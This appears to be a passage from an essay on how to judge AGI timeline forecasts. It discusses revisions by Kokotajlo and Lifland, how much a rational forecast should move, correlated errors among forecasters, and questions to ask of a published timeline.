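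The size of the changes is more informative. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which suggests a chance of about 20% by the end of 2027. His chance for a SAR by then can't have been higher, since a SAR must also qualify as an Automated Coder. By November, Lifland and his colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. A forecaster who starts at 20% and follows the rule should reach 50% or more at most 40% of the time, because a 40% chance of holding a 50% forecast already accounts for the full 20%. Lifland's revision was therefore large, but compatible with his August forecast. It was much less expected under the team's formal model, which had given the speed-up that prompted the change less than a 4% chance.

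Repeated reversals are harder to defend, because a rational forecaster should expect to move only so much over the life of a question. If the starting probability is p, the squares of all the later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, then the end of 2030, then about mid-2029, and by November 2026 it was probably close to 2028 again or earlier. He has not published a simple series of probabilities for AGI by the end of 2028, but 50%, 30%, 45% and 70% would fit those medians. With these invented figures, the squared changes are

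0.20² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.125.

That is half the total movement he should have expected before the question was settled. Yet the answer is nearly as uncertain at 70% as it was at 50%, since 0.7 × 0.3 is 0.21 and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. So much movement with so little gain in certainty suggests that at least one revision gave too much weight to recent news. This is only weak evidence, because a careful forecaster could have made the same revisions if a year of slow progress had been followed by a year of fast progress.

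The revisions seem to me to be evidence of both responsiveness and ignorance.

The team explained each change and moved in both directions as evidence came in. But a forecaster can follow the rule perfectly and still know very little, like someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads. The dates moved because the team had been unsure about basic quantities, such as how fast time horizons were growing and how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. Between January and August 2026, both men's medians for the Automated Coder moved by about two years. The current dates could move that far again, in either direction.

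### Ten forecasters or one and a half?

Several forecasters naming similar dates looks like stronger evidence than one forecaster naming a date. How much stronger depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is as reliable as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, this gives

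10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 1.6.

Recruiting more forecasters of the same kind adds little. A hundred of them provide about as much information as 1.66 independent forecasters, and adding more can't raise that figure above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. One forecaster of equal skill with unrelated errors would add more than the last ninety of the hundred.

The 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the true correlation for AGI dates until AGI arrives and the errors are known. It is probably well above zero, though, because Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all relied on METR's time-horizon trend, which the AI Futures Project in April called the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. If METR's tasks turn out to be a poor guide to real research, all three will have made the same mistake.

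A shared source can mislead a whole group, as the outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey did. Another thousand respondents would not have removed the error, because they would have started from the same figure.

Forecasters also defer to one another. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that when Kokotajlo chose a doubling time for coding uplift in August, he was partly deferring to Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. In the team's simple model, this delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by six months.

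The AI Futures Project also gives some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies. In April, it noted that some researchers it respects expected automated AI research even sooner than it did, and were repeating their predictions in public and in private. The team reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt the date, so the fact that some people do must count slightly in its favour. It also noted that many other researchers expect later dates.

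Deferring to well-informed people is reasonable and probably makes each forecast more accurate, but it also makes agreement among the forecasts less informative. A reader who treats Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and the company researchers as four independent sources will count some of the same opinions more than once.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are not independent just because their dates differ. In 2026, Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder were consistently about two years later than Kokotajlo's, yet both shifted to earlier dates in April and again in August. Forecasters can disagree about a date and still misread the same news in the same way. Agreement would mean more if it came from people who used different evidence and did not follow each other's work. LEAP's experts come closer to that. Their median for AGI in spring 2026 was 2050, though that forecast used a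 different definition and assumed that AGI arrives this century.

### Reading a published timeline

Readers can learn more from a timeline by asking what event it describes, how wide its range is, which inputs matter most and what evidence would change it. These questions are useful to ask about the November update from Lifland and colleagues, partly because the team published it quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to affect the main conclusions.

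The predicted event is a SAR inside one company, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Someone planning a career or a pension may care more about when AI will be cheap and widely used. They would also need to estimate how long adoption will take, and the update's evidence about Anthropic is of little help with that.

The 35% to 65% range for the chance of TED-AI before 2028 shows how much the team's members disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. Even the most confident member leaves a 35% chance that TED-AI will not arrive by then. A reader planning for that case needs a late date as well as a median. For example, Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder left a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070.

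The most important input is the estimate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The low end of METR's range implies only about 1.2 times. A reader who finds the lower figure more plausible can ask the forecaster what date it implies, and has reason to be wary if the forecaster cannot say roughly how far the date would move.

The most useful timelines also include milestones to expect along the way, as Greenblatt set out for Anthropic's early-2027 prediction. One sign that a SAR is on track for 2027 would be Anthropic's progress continuing to accelerate. If progress is still only about twice the old rate in mid-2027, the date should move later.
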